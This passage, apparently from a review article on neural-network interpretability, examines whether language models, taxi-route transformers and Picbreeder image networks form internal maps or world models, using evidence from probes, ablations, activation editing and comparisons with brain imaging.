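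The same copying could also produce the picture. Suppose four words lie in a row, apple–bird–sand–milk, and their vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other. The average of its neighbours' vectors is then added to each vector. Similarity in the table is measured as in the odd-one-out task.

| Pair | Links apart | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and bird | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
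| Apple and sand | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Apple and milk | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Apple and sand never appear next to each other, but their vectors become similar because each now includes part of bird's vector. In the article's test with 16 random vectors, one round of this averaging produced a recognisable 4 × 4 grid.

Removing attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B supports this account.

| Heads removed | Probability on valid words | Grid in the plot |
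|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | Clear |
| 32 other heads chosen at random | About 85% | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 30% | Disrupted |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that the model can keep the grid in its activations and still predict badly.

Park and colleagues had also considered copying. They calculated how accuracy would rise if the model could name a neighbour perfectly after one or two examples, and neither curve fitted the model's actual accuracy. But this does not rule out copying that becomes more reliable with each example. They also shifted a word's activation to another word's position along the first two components. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. So those directions affect the output,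 but the shift may have made the model treat "apple" partly as "sand" and copy sand's neighbours.

The averaging account is incomplete. It doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text. The toy calculation also adds whole vectors, whereas a real attention head transforms what it copies.

### Does the model do more than copy?

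Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that a language model does more than copy when it picks up a hidden graph from text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a text that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When each graph supplied half the text, both were visible in the model's activations, in perpendicular directions. The researchers argue that copying alone would have blended the two graphs.

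They also ran the model on a grid text and a ring text that ended with the same word, then replaced the final activation in the ring run with the one from the grid run. Late in the network, this swap almost completely transferred the preference for the grid's neighbours. The model also favoured grid links that had never appeared in the ring text. However, the model had read the grid text before it produced the transferred activation, so that activation may already have contained a prediction copied from the text.

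A second intervention is harder to explain that way. Kowalyshyn and colleagues calculated the average difference between grid and ring activations and added five times this difference to the activations for new ring texts. This moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. The result suggests a general signal for "grid rather than ring", although adding it was much less effective at promoting particular links absent from the ring text.

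Their version of the energy should have fallen as linked words moved together, but it was slightly higher after 1,400 words than after a short text (0.83 compared with 0.79). They conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph both contribute. This seems reasonable, though the evidence for copying is stronger.

### Could averaging explain the brain signal?

The people in the scanner might also have learned something simpler than a map. If the brain's response to one picture lingers while the next appears, the brain may come to represent the two more similarly. As with apple and sand, this could make the representations of objects two links apart more similar than those of objects three links apart. The gradual fall in similarity with distance is therefore not evidence that anyone learned the graph as a whole.

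Garvert and colleagues tested one version of this idea by comparing two predictors of the signal: the number of links between two objects and the average number of pictures that had separated them during training. The number of links predicted the signal (p = 0.003), but the average separation did not (p = 0.22). However, long gaps contribute most to an average, whereas an association formed by closeness in time would depend mainly on short gaps.

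Garvert and colleagues favour a measure called communicability, which counts all the routes between two objects and gives longer ones less weight:

*C* = **I** + **A** + **A**²/2! + **A**³/3! + …

The matrix **A** contains a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, **I** is the identity matrix, and **A**ⁿ counts the routes of *n* links between each pair. Communicability can differ between pairs at the same link distance. On a grid, for example, diagonal neighbours are two links apart, and so are two words in a straight line with one word between them. The diagonal pair has two routes of that length, which add 2/2! = 1 to its communicability, and the straight pair has one, which adds 1/2.

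In the left side of the brain, communicability predicted the signal even after the researchers controlled for straight-line distance on a drawing of the graph. Communicability also predicted reaction times in a separate group of 26 people, who responded faster to an object when the previous one was well connected to it. Link distance did not predict these reaction times.

Communicability closely resembles the successor representation, a theory in which the brain represents each item by what is likely to follow it, with later items counting less. Such predictions could help someone plan a route, but the good fit does not show whether the brain uses the graph this way, because a tally of which pictures tended to come soon after each one would look much the same.

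### The same graph without the same mechanism

Park and colleagues note that their results resemble those of the brain study. In both cases, researchers chose a graph of relatedness and then recovered it from measurements taken inside the system. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking map of ChatGPT's knowledge, because the recovered graph could have failed to match the chosen one.

| | People | Language model |
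|---|---|---|
| Items on the graph | 12 pictures | 10 to 30 words in the main examples |
| Length of sequence | About 1,600 pictures | Up to about 1,400 words |
| Task | Judge orientation | Predict the next word |
| Time of measurement | The next day | While reading |
| Evidence of similarity | Weakened response | Distance between activation vectors |

The resemblance does not show that people and the model learned the graph in the same way. Reading a prompt changes a model's activations but not its weights, so the model loses the graph when the prompt is removed. The participants retained the graph overnight, so their brains must have stored it in a lasting form. Repetition suppression also cannot identify the cells or connections involved, whereas researchers could remove individual attention heads from the model.

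Park and colleagues prove that if the vectors minimize the energy without collapsing onto a single line or point, their first two components will give a standard drawing of the graph. Any process that brings linked items close enough together will therefore produce much the same drawing, so the drawings alone cannot show which process produced them.

### Using the graph for another task

A model with a usable map should be able to use it to answer a new kind of question. Lepori and colleagues first made a small change, placing the walk in a user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the last word and the model's prediction. Their four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13b, did much worse than when they continued the walk directly, yet their activations matched the graph about equally well in both cases. Copying would explain the worse performance, since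 an induction head looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text, and the current token was now a formatting token instead of a word from the walk.

The researchers then gave the models a walk followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid", and asked them to apply the rule to another word. The best scores on a 16-word grid were around 40%, while picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33% on one-step rules. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could often learn the rule but not apply it to a grid they had to infer. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert".

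They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which can reason in writing before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Companies have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) made the graph more useful by showing the model up to 32 worked examples before the question, each with its own walk and its own arrangement of words. This improved accuracy on all five graph shapes they tested in three Qwen3 models. Examples from a graph of a different shape also helped.

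A probe recovered the graph about equally well with or without the worked examples. However, the examples shifted the graph to different directions in the activation space, and the model paid more attention to the walk. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that carried the graph and compared the damage with that from erasing the same number of random directions. The extra damage was greater when the model had seen worked examples, which suggests that the examples made it rely on the graph more. The researchers describe the model's use of the graph as still partial, and some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as ruling out unlikely words.

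### People who had to use the graph

The participants in the 2017 study never had to use what they had learned. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026) trained 23 people for three days on two graphs with the same shape and the same 17 objects, arranged differently. In the scanner, the background colour indicated which graph applied, and participants sometimes had to choose which of two objects was fewer steps from a third. They were right about 79% of the time in the first session and improved in the second, between a day and a week later. They took longer when the object they chose was further away on the graph.

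People can therefore use a learned graph to answer questions about distance, at least after long training on the associations. It is less clear that they use the signal Garvert and colleagues found to do this. When the researchers combined the two sessions, a signal in the left medial temporal lobe, which includes the entorhinal cortex, followed distances on both graphs. But in the second session they found no sign of this signal for the graph that applied, even though performance had improved.

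By then another signal had appeared in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. When the background changed from blue to red, the response depended on how far apart the two objects' positions were on the shared shape, regardless of which objects occupied them. Averaging neighbouring objects would not produce this pattern, because objects close together on one graph were not generally close together on the other. The signal is therefore better evidence of an abstract map, but still a correlation. To test whether people rely on it, researchers would have to disrupt it and see whether participants misjudged distances.

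## A taxi model whose routes hid an accurate map

Turn-by-turn directions record a journey on a street map, much as the word sequences in the hidden-graph experiments recorded walks on a grid or a ring. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi rides to test whether the networks would recover the street map. Judging mainly from the networks' outputs, they concluded that none had come close. Two years later, another team looked inside one of these networks and found an accurate map.

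### Learning Manhattan from directions

The map has 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets, each running in one of eight compass directions. No two streets leave the same intersection in the same direction, so a starting point and a list of directions determine a route.

Vafa and colleagues started from records of real taxi rides but generated the routes in three ways. One set contained shortest paths. A second, "noisy" set contained shortest paths calculated with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks. Each training example gave a ride's origin and destination, then its directions one by one, then a marker for the end of the ride. The training data did not include the map. The researchers trained networks on each set and analysed the best one from each, which had 89 million parameters for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for each of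 the other two sets.

By the usual standards, all three networks had learned the map. For origin-destination pairs absent from their training data, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly 100% of the turns they ranked first were legal. A linear probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from their activations with an accuracy between 0.91 and 0.99.

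### Why legal moves prove little

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of the game Connect 4 to show that legal moves can prove very little. Two players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full, and nobody wins. The state of the game is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if the chosen column still has room.

Suppose a game has seven columns that each hold up to 1,000 disks, and a program picks columns at random without keeping track of the board. A column can contain anywhere from 0 to 1,000 disks, and it has room in all but one of those 1,001 cases. All seven columns therefore have room in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, of the possible states, and in those states any move the program picks is legal.

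A better test comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations (as long as the description of the system has no redundant states). For example, two games might differ only in the first column, which has 996 disks in one game and 997 in the other. Three more disks fit in that column in both games, but a fourth fits only in the game with 996. Telling the two states apart therefore requires checking at least four moves ahead.

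### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The compression test compares two routes that have reached the same intersection and are headed to the same destination. A network that has recovered the map should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after the first route. The pair passed only if the network gave every move in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second route.

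The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states. The network should accept some continuations after one route that it rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that the network makes.

| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
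|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half the states. It passed every time when the researchers shortened the continuations to a single move.

A transformer can do well on both tests. Vafa and colleagues also ran them on two existing networks that predict moves in the board game Othello. The network trained on artificial games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The two had scored about equally on older tests.

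### A map with impossible streets

The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes seemed to imply. They sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and gave them to an algorithm that traces each route along real streets for as long as it can. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds a street that lets the rest of the route work for as many moves as possible.

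The map drawn from the random-walk network's routes had some streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers to cross the streets below. To test whether occasional random errors could explain this, the researchers took correct routes and added random errors to a fifth of them, the same share of the network's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

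Detours also led to invalid routes. When the researchers randomly replaced 10% of the shortest-path network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk network still performed well at that rate, but only 74% of its routes were valid when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. That fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

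A network's routes can show only that something goes wrong between its input and output. An illegal turn could result from an incorrect map, or from the network losing track of the taxi's position on a correct one. Yet MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) told the public that a model could give near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

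### Inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over the moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections. They used the resulting direction as that intersection's feature.

To locate the taxi on new rides, the researchers picked the intersection feature that best matched the current activations. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. To find which moves the network treats as legal at an intersection, they passed its average activations through the network's output layer, which converts activations into probabilities for the next move. For 99.4% of intersections, the moves with a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones.

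To count as a map, a list of intersections and their legal moves must also include where each street leads. Beckmann and colleagues therefore inserted the feature for one intersection into the network, gave the network a move, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and was among the top five for 93.3%. Because the researchers changed the internal state themselves, this is evidence of causal influence between the nodes. For each of the eight moves, they also trained a probe to predict the next intersection from the network's activations during ordinary rides. On intersections left out of the training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, even though many of the predictions were for turns the taxi did not take.

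In the most direct test of whether the network uses these features, the researchers edited its activations to represent a different taxi position. Suppose the destination is one block north of the taxi. The researchers subtract the feature for the taxi's real position and add the feature for an intersection one block east of the destination. If the network relies on these features, it should now turn west. In 200 such scenes, it made the predicted move 93% of the time, compared with never when the researchers left the activations alone and 8% when they used the features of random intersections. In a larger set of scenes, the edit succeeded more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

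### Keeping track of the taxi and its destination

The network computes the taxi's current position from the positions it computed after earlier moves. When Beckmann and colleagues erased those earlier positions on rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection from the network fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the six most recent positions brought it back to 91.7%.

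The network represents direction with what the researchers call a goal compass. In one plane of the activation space, the angle of the activation vector matches the bearing from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers set this angle to a direction they chose, the taxi headed roughly that way. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves remained legal, but the taxi often wandered. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, it arrived on 23% of rides instead of 94%.

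The compass and the map therefore have different functions. Someone who saw only that the taxi missed its destination might blame the map, even though removing the compass caused these failures.

### How an accurate map produces illegal turns

The network stores its intersection features in superposition. Most of the variation among the 4,516 features fits into 244 dimensions, and the average feature is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. Activating one feature therefore partly activates others. This usually causes no error, because the correct feature is still the strongest. But if its signal is weak and other activity is high, the feature for a different intersection can be stronger.

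Suppose the taxi is at an intersection with streets leading north and east, but the network's strongest feature is the one for an intersection with streets leading north and west. The mistake goes unnoticed if the network outputs north, since that turn is legal. But if it outputs west, the turn is illegal, and the reconstruction algorithm may draw a street that exists neither in Manhattan nor in the network's internal map.

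Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which moves are legal there. For 91% of intersections, the feature was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. They call this arrangement affordance packing. It limits the damage when the network mistakes one intersection for another, because the intersections it is most likely to confuse often allow the same moves. The network can then still make a legal move and correct itself by looking back at earlier parts of the route.

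Serious errors mostly occur in situations that were rare in training. The training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while the pairs used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves apart. The network also meandered because it had learned from random walks, so it could still be far from its destination after many moves. Beckmann and colleagues looked at moments when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These were 0.1% of the moments in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the long test rides, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. Overall, the network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of the long rides.

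The researchers then tried to repair the errors by changing the activations just before an illegal turn. Their two main methods were strengthening the signal for the correct intersection and clearing other activity from the dimensions that represent position.

| State before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Drop in illegal-turn probability after clearing other activity |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping feature is strongest | 25% | 80% |
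| The correct intersection is strongest, but others interfere | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with little overlap is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal for giving up is active and position is noisy | 16% | 74% |

In the third group, where the correct signal was weakest, strengthening that signal worked better and reduced the probability by 75%. Most of the remaining illegal turns were drawn by chance when the network had given illegal turns a total probability of less than 0.1%.

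In the earlier comparison, Vafa and colleagues corrupted routes with random errors, but the network's errors were concentrated in particular situations and often came from confusing one intersection with another. The comparison therefore ruled out an accurate map with random errors, but the network could still have had an accurate map and made systematic errors about position.

### Why the compression test failed

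A network that responds differently to two routes ending at the same intersection may still represent their endpoints as the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, of which 94 had failed. In every pair, both routes activated the feature for the correct, shared intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations.

The test is very strict because a single bad move in thirty continuations of about 80 moves each, or about 2,400 moves in total, is enough to fail. If bad moves occurred independently, a network that made one bad move in every 3,500 would fail about half the time.

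To see how much the continuations mattered, the researchers took pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. More distant destinations led to longer continuations and harder rides.

| Moves to the destination | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

Across all distances tested, both routes activated the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. The score therefore fell because the rest of the ride became harder, while the network still recognised the shared starting point.

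A high score can also mislead. Very early in training, a smaller network reached a compression score of 0.40 when only 1.8% of its long rides stayed on real streets. The network could apparently pass the test by giving the same wrong continuations after both routes.

Beckmann and colleagues also tried giving the model the correct position during the tests by adding the feature for the taxi's true intersection after every move. The share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on the hardest detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This confirms that losing track of position causes some of the failures. But the last two scores remained well below perfect, so either the repair does not fully restore the position or other faults also contribute.

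### The shortest-path networks had much poorer maps

The discovery does not rescue all three networks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the two trained on shortest paths.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
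| Next intersection predicted by the probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Median error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

For these two networks, the evidence from inside the networks largely supports Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion. Both tracked direction but had only a poor map. This would explain why they could head for a destination on ordinary rides but failed when detours took them onto unusual routes.

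The first row may make the shortest-path network look worse than it is. In a separate experiment, a trained probe read the taxi's position from this network with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. But when the researchers used the probe's directions for teleportation, changing the activations to affect the next move, only 20.5% of the edits worked, compared with 35.5% for the averages.

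The kind of route a network is trained on seems to matter more than the amount of training. Shortest paths leave out many legal turns that lead away from the destination, so a network may be able to predict such routes without learning every street. A lack of training does not explain the difference between the networks, since the one trained on noisy shortest paths had the same architecture as the random-walk network and processed more text (8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion).

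Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller random-walk network as it trained. After 1% of the training, it had the right set of legal moves for 98% of intersections and a fairly accurate compass, but they could reliably read the taxi's position at only 22% of intersections. By the end of training, they could do so at 99.6%. The network seems to have first grouped intersections by their legal moves and only later learned to distinguish the intersections within each group.

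### Having a map and using it

Whether the random-walk network has a "world model" depends partly on the definition. Vafa and colleagues counted the map as recovered only if the network could generate every legal route and no illegal ones. The network fails that standard regardless of what has been found inside it.

*What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model by what is inside the network. A network contains one if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can convert its activations into a simplified state of the world. The paper adds conditions to exclude trivial cases. For example, the same information must not be just as easy to read from the input. For the world model to count as causal, the network's output must also depend on it. The paper gives the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe by looking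 up every sequence of moves in a table. The program would predict the board perfectly, but it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

By this definition, there is a good case that the random-walk network has a world model and uses it causally. The teleportation experiment supports the causal part. A linear readout of the intersection features predicted latitude and longitude almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) but did much worse on an untrained network (about 0.5), which is some evidence that training produced the map. Li and colleagues also allow for a network that combines an imperfect world model with unreliable shortcuts.

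The argument for judging networks by their behaviour is that people want to use them for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that a network's internal mechanisms may not reflect how it behaves on new data. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. In another experiment, networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

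Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, alongside features that distinguished individual intersections. Grouping states by their legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot tell them apart. However, nobody has shown that the planet or Othello networks contain an accurate but poorly used model like the taxi network's. The results for shortest paths show that some networks fail because they lack such a model.

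It is reasonable to say that an unreliable map is not yet a world model, if "world model" means something people can depend on in unfamiliar situations. But that does not show that the reconstructed map matches what is inside the network. A person with an accurate street map can still take a wrong turn after mistaking one corner for another, and a better map would not help. In the hidden-graph experiments, Lepori and colleagues found representations that the models could hardly use for a new task. The taxi network, by contrast, does use its map, and it mostly fails when the position signal weakens on long rides.

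Beckmann and colleagues knew every intersection and street in advance and could label the activations with the taxi's true position. Researchers studying ChatGPT or a brain lack this advantage. The taxi result shows that a network can contain an accurate graph that its outputs obscure, but the method would not find a graph unless researchers could already list its nodes.

### Training for a more coherent map

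In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) changed the training to encourage a transformer to keep track of its state. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so ordinary training does little to make it summarise the past in one place. They added a small second network that receives only the transformer's current activation vector and the next move, and predicts the transformer's next activation vector. This is easiest if the current vector already contains everything relevant about the past. They discarded the second network after training.

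On the random-walk rides, this raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. It also raised the share of valid routes under heavy random detours from 85% to 95%. The reconstructed map had fewer false streets, and most of them were short. But a network trained to predict several future moves also reached 95% with detours, and its compression score was only 0.64.

Beckmann and colleagues tested Teoh and colleagues' ordinary and modified networks with the original compression test and the harder detours. The modified network behaved only slightly better, with compression rising from 0.52 to 0.56 and detour success from 77.5% to 78.5%. Probes for the next intersection improved more, from 81.9% to 94.8%. But inserting an intersection feature and a move brought the correct next intersection into the top five for only 17.5% of streets in the modified network, compared with 39.7% in the ordinary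 one. Beckmann and colleagues suspect this test is too artificial for these networks because it supplies only one earlier position. The evidence that the modified training improves the map's streets therefore comes mainly from probes, which cannot show that the network uses those streets.

Training a network to predict several moves ahead can teach it connections that don't exist, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. They trained a very simple model on two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened the link from A to D, which appears in neither route. Both C and D lead to E, so training the model to get from A to E rewarded both as intermediate steps.

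Zhong and colleagues tried to discourage such shortcuts by training networks to match their predictions to the activations produced along the real route. On the shortest-path taxi rides, their best version raised the compression score from 0.108 to 0.143 and probe accuracy from 0.926 to 0.967, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. The gain in compression is small compared with the difference between the original networks, which scored 0.10 after training on shortest paths and 0.50 after training on random walks.

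## Two networks that draw the same picture in different ways

The taxi network's routes made its internal map look worse than it was. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that the opposite can also happen, and that a network with faultless output can have disorderly internal representations. Their main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

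### A network whose whole behaviour is one picture

Each network takes a pixel's horizontal coordinate *x*, vertical coordinate *y* and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that shows all of its responses, whereas nobody could write down a language model's response to every possible prompt.

Researchers can draw each hidden neuron in the same way, by colouring every pixel according to the neuron's activation there. A neuron that applies a bell-shaped function to *x* has the same activation (0.56) at *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5, so its picture is symmetrical. If later neurons use it to draw an eye, the eye appears on both sides of the face. Another network might use separate neurons to draw the left and right eyes. The two faces could look identical, but changing one weight might alter both eyes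 in the first network and only one in the second.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. Their ideal is a "unified factored representation", in which the network handles each concept once and keeps different concepts separate.

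### A bred skull and a trained copy

The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then made small random changes to the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons or connections, and showed the offspring. Visitors could publish their pictures for others to continue breeding.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull picture at 256 × 256 pixels. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. After 100,000 adjustments, the new network's picture looked the same as the original.

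| | Bred skull | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the hidden neurons | 24 distinct ones, highly organised | Many more, in a disorderly patchwork |
| Left–right symmetry | Appears in early layers | Appears only in the output |
| Changing a single weight | Can open the mouth or close one eye | Distorts the skull |

In the bred network, different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing particular weights changes particular parts of the face, so we could draw the network as a small concept graph whose edges show causal influence. The same contrast between bred and trained networks appears for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained copy, weights that change the apple's size also change its stem.

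The number 24 makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is, because it leaves out repeated patterns. The bred network has many of these because the rewritten version passes patterns unchanged from layer to layer. Nothing would lead a network that starts from random weights to copy patterns this way. The symmetry and the effects of changing weights are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues chose flattering examples of these effects for both networks, but they say the examples are typical and have published the full set.

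### Could the trained skull be orderly along other axes?

Features need not line up with individual neurons, so the trained network could have orderly features even though its neurons look jumbled. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features with principal component analysis and found slightly more order in the trained network, but far less than in the bred one. They also changed the weights in random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight after randomly rotating the axes of weight space. The bred network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still fell apart.

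The objection fails for symmetry, because if all the features in a layer were symmetrical, any mixture of them would be too, including the neurons. The trained skull's neurons are not all symmetrical, so no rotation could make all its features symmetrical. A rotation could still hide a separation between features such as the eyes and the mouth. The random changes are evidence against this, but they might not reveal a few orderly directions among many disorderly ones.

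The interiors were still disorderly when the researchers trained copies that used only ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The disorder can therefore arise without the unusual mix of functions in the original networks, which includes sines and bell curves.

### Did the visitors breed the order in?

People like symmetrical pictures, and Picbreeder's visitors chose which networks to breed. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th steps of breeding, and a face appeared before anything resembled a skull. Later pictures inherited both. The trained copy was given only the finished picture, so the two networks differ in several ways at once: how the search was guided, the order in which features appeared, and whether the network started small and grew.

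Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes, though they suspect that aiming directly at a fixed target accounts for much of the damage. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran the same kind of evolution without visitors, using existing Picbreeder pictures as targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reruns Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, but it aims to recreate the conditions of the original search, not the quality of the networks' internal structure.

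Gradient descent can itself produce some of the order. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the bred network's wiring pattern, randomised the other weights and retrained it. With suitable settings, many of the hidden patterns became symmetrical. They also took an ordinary trained network and repeatedly deleted one neuron from each pair with similar patterns, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns.

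To measure order, they changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed a skull. Networks cut by similarity scored above zero, while networks cut to the same size with three standard methods scored zero. The measure is crude because a weight that barely affects the picture also passes. The method worked only near a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture.

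### From a skull to a language model

The skull network learns one picture and is judged only on pixels it was trained on, so a general rule would be of little use to it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn a single representation of symmetry for all of them. Do and colleagues found that the order disappeared when they trained one network on three pictures, but this is a weak test of the idea if the pictures have little in common.

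For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from behaviour. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9. They conclude that it had separate procedures for adding different kinds of things. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

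These examples are weak evidence. GPT-3 might have used one procedure for adding and sometimes applied it to the wrong numbers. Kumar and colleagues also cited the taxi model's incoherent routes as a possible result of fractured knowledge, before anyone had found the accurate map inside the random-walk network. They rightly note that a newer model's correct answers would not prove that its interior is orderly, but then neither success nor failure on such questions can settle whether a model's knowledge is fractured.

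The evidence from newer models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues point out that researchers have found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and the days of the week in language models. (Sheppard works with two of the original study's authors.) But GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when experimenters reworded prompts without changing their meaning. One possibility is that models represent common topics well and rare ones badly.

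### Training a network to be orderly

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to make gradient descent produce more regular interiors. They added a second network, a "unified factored organizer" (UFO), that compresses each hidden neuron's picture to two numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The main network learns to minimise

error in the output + λ × error in the rebuilt patterns

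where λ sets how much the second error counts. An irregular pattern is hard to rebuild from two numbers, so this rewards regular ones. The researchers rescale every pattern first, which prevents the main network from reducing the error just by making its activations tiny. The organiser learns only from the parts it already rebuilds best, so that it does not adapt to the irregular parts.

In successful runs, a network trained this way drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary network, but its hidden patterns were more symmetrical. It drew the insect's small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the researchers judged the improvement by eye.

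They then tested whether regularity helps a network solve new problems, using division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. Networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. All the runs in the table used weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero and shortens the delay.

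| Addition to the training | Median steps to reach 99% on new problems | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organiser for individual neurons | 48,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Organiser for individual attention links | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organiser for each layer's attention | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, with random weights that never change | 33,000 | 8 of 8 |

The best version needed about one-twelfth as many steps. Without weight decay, it reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs never reached 99%.

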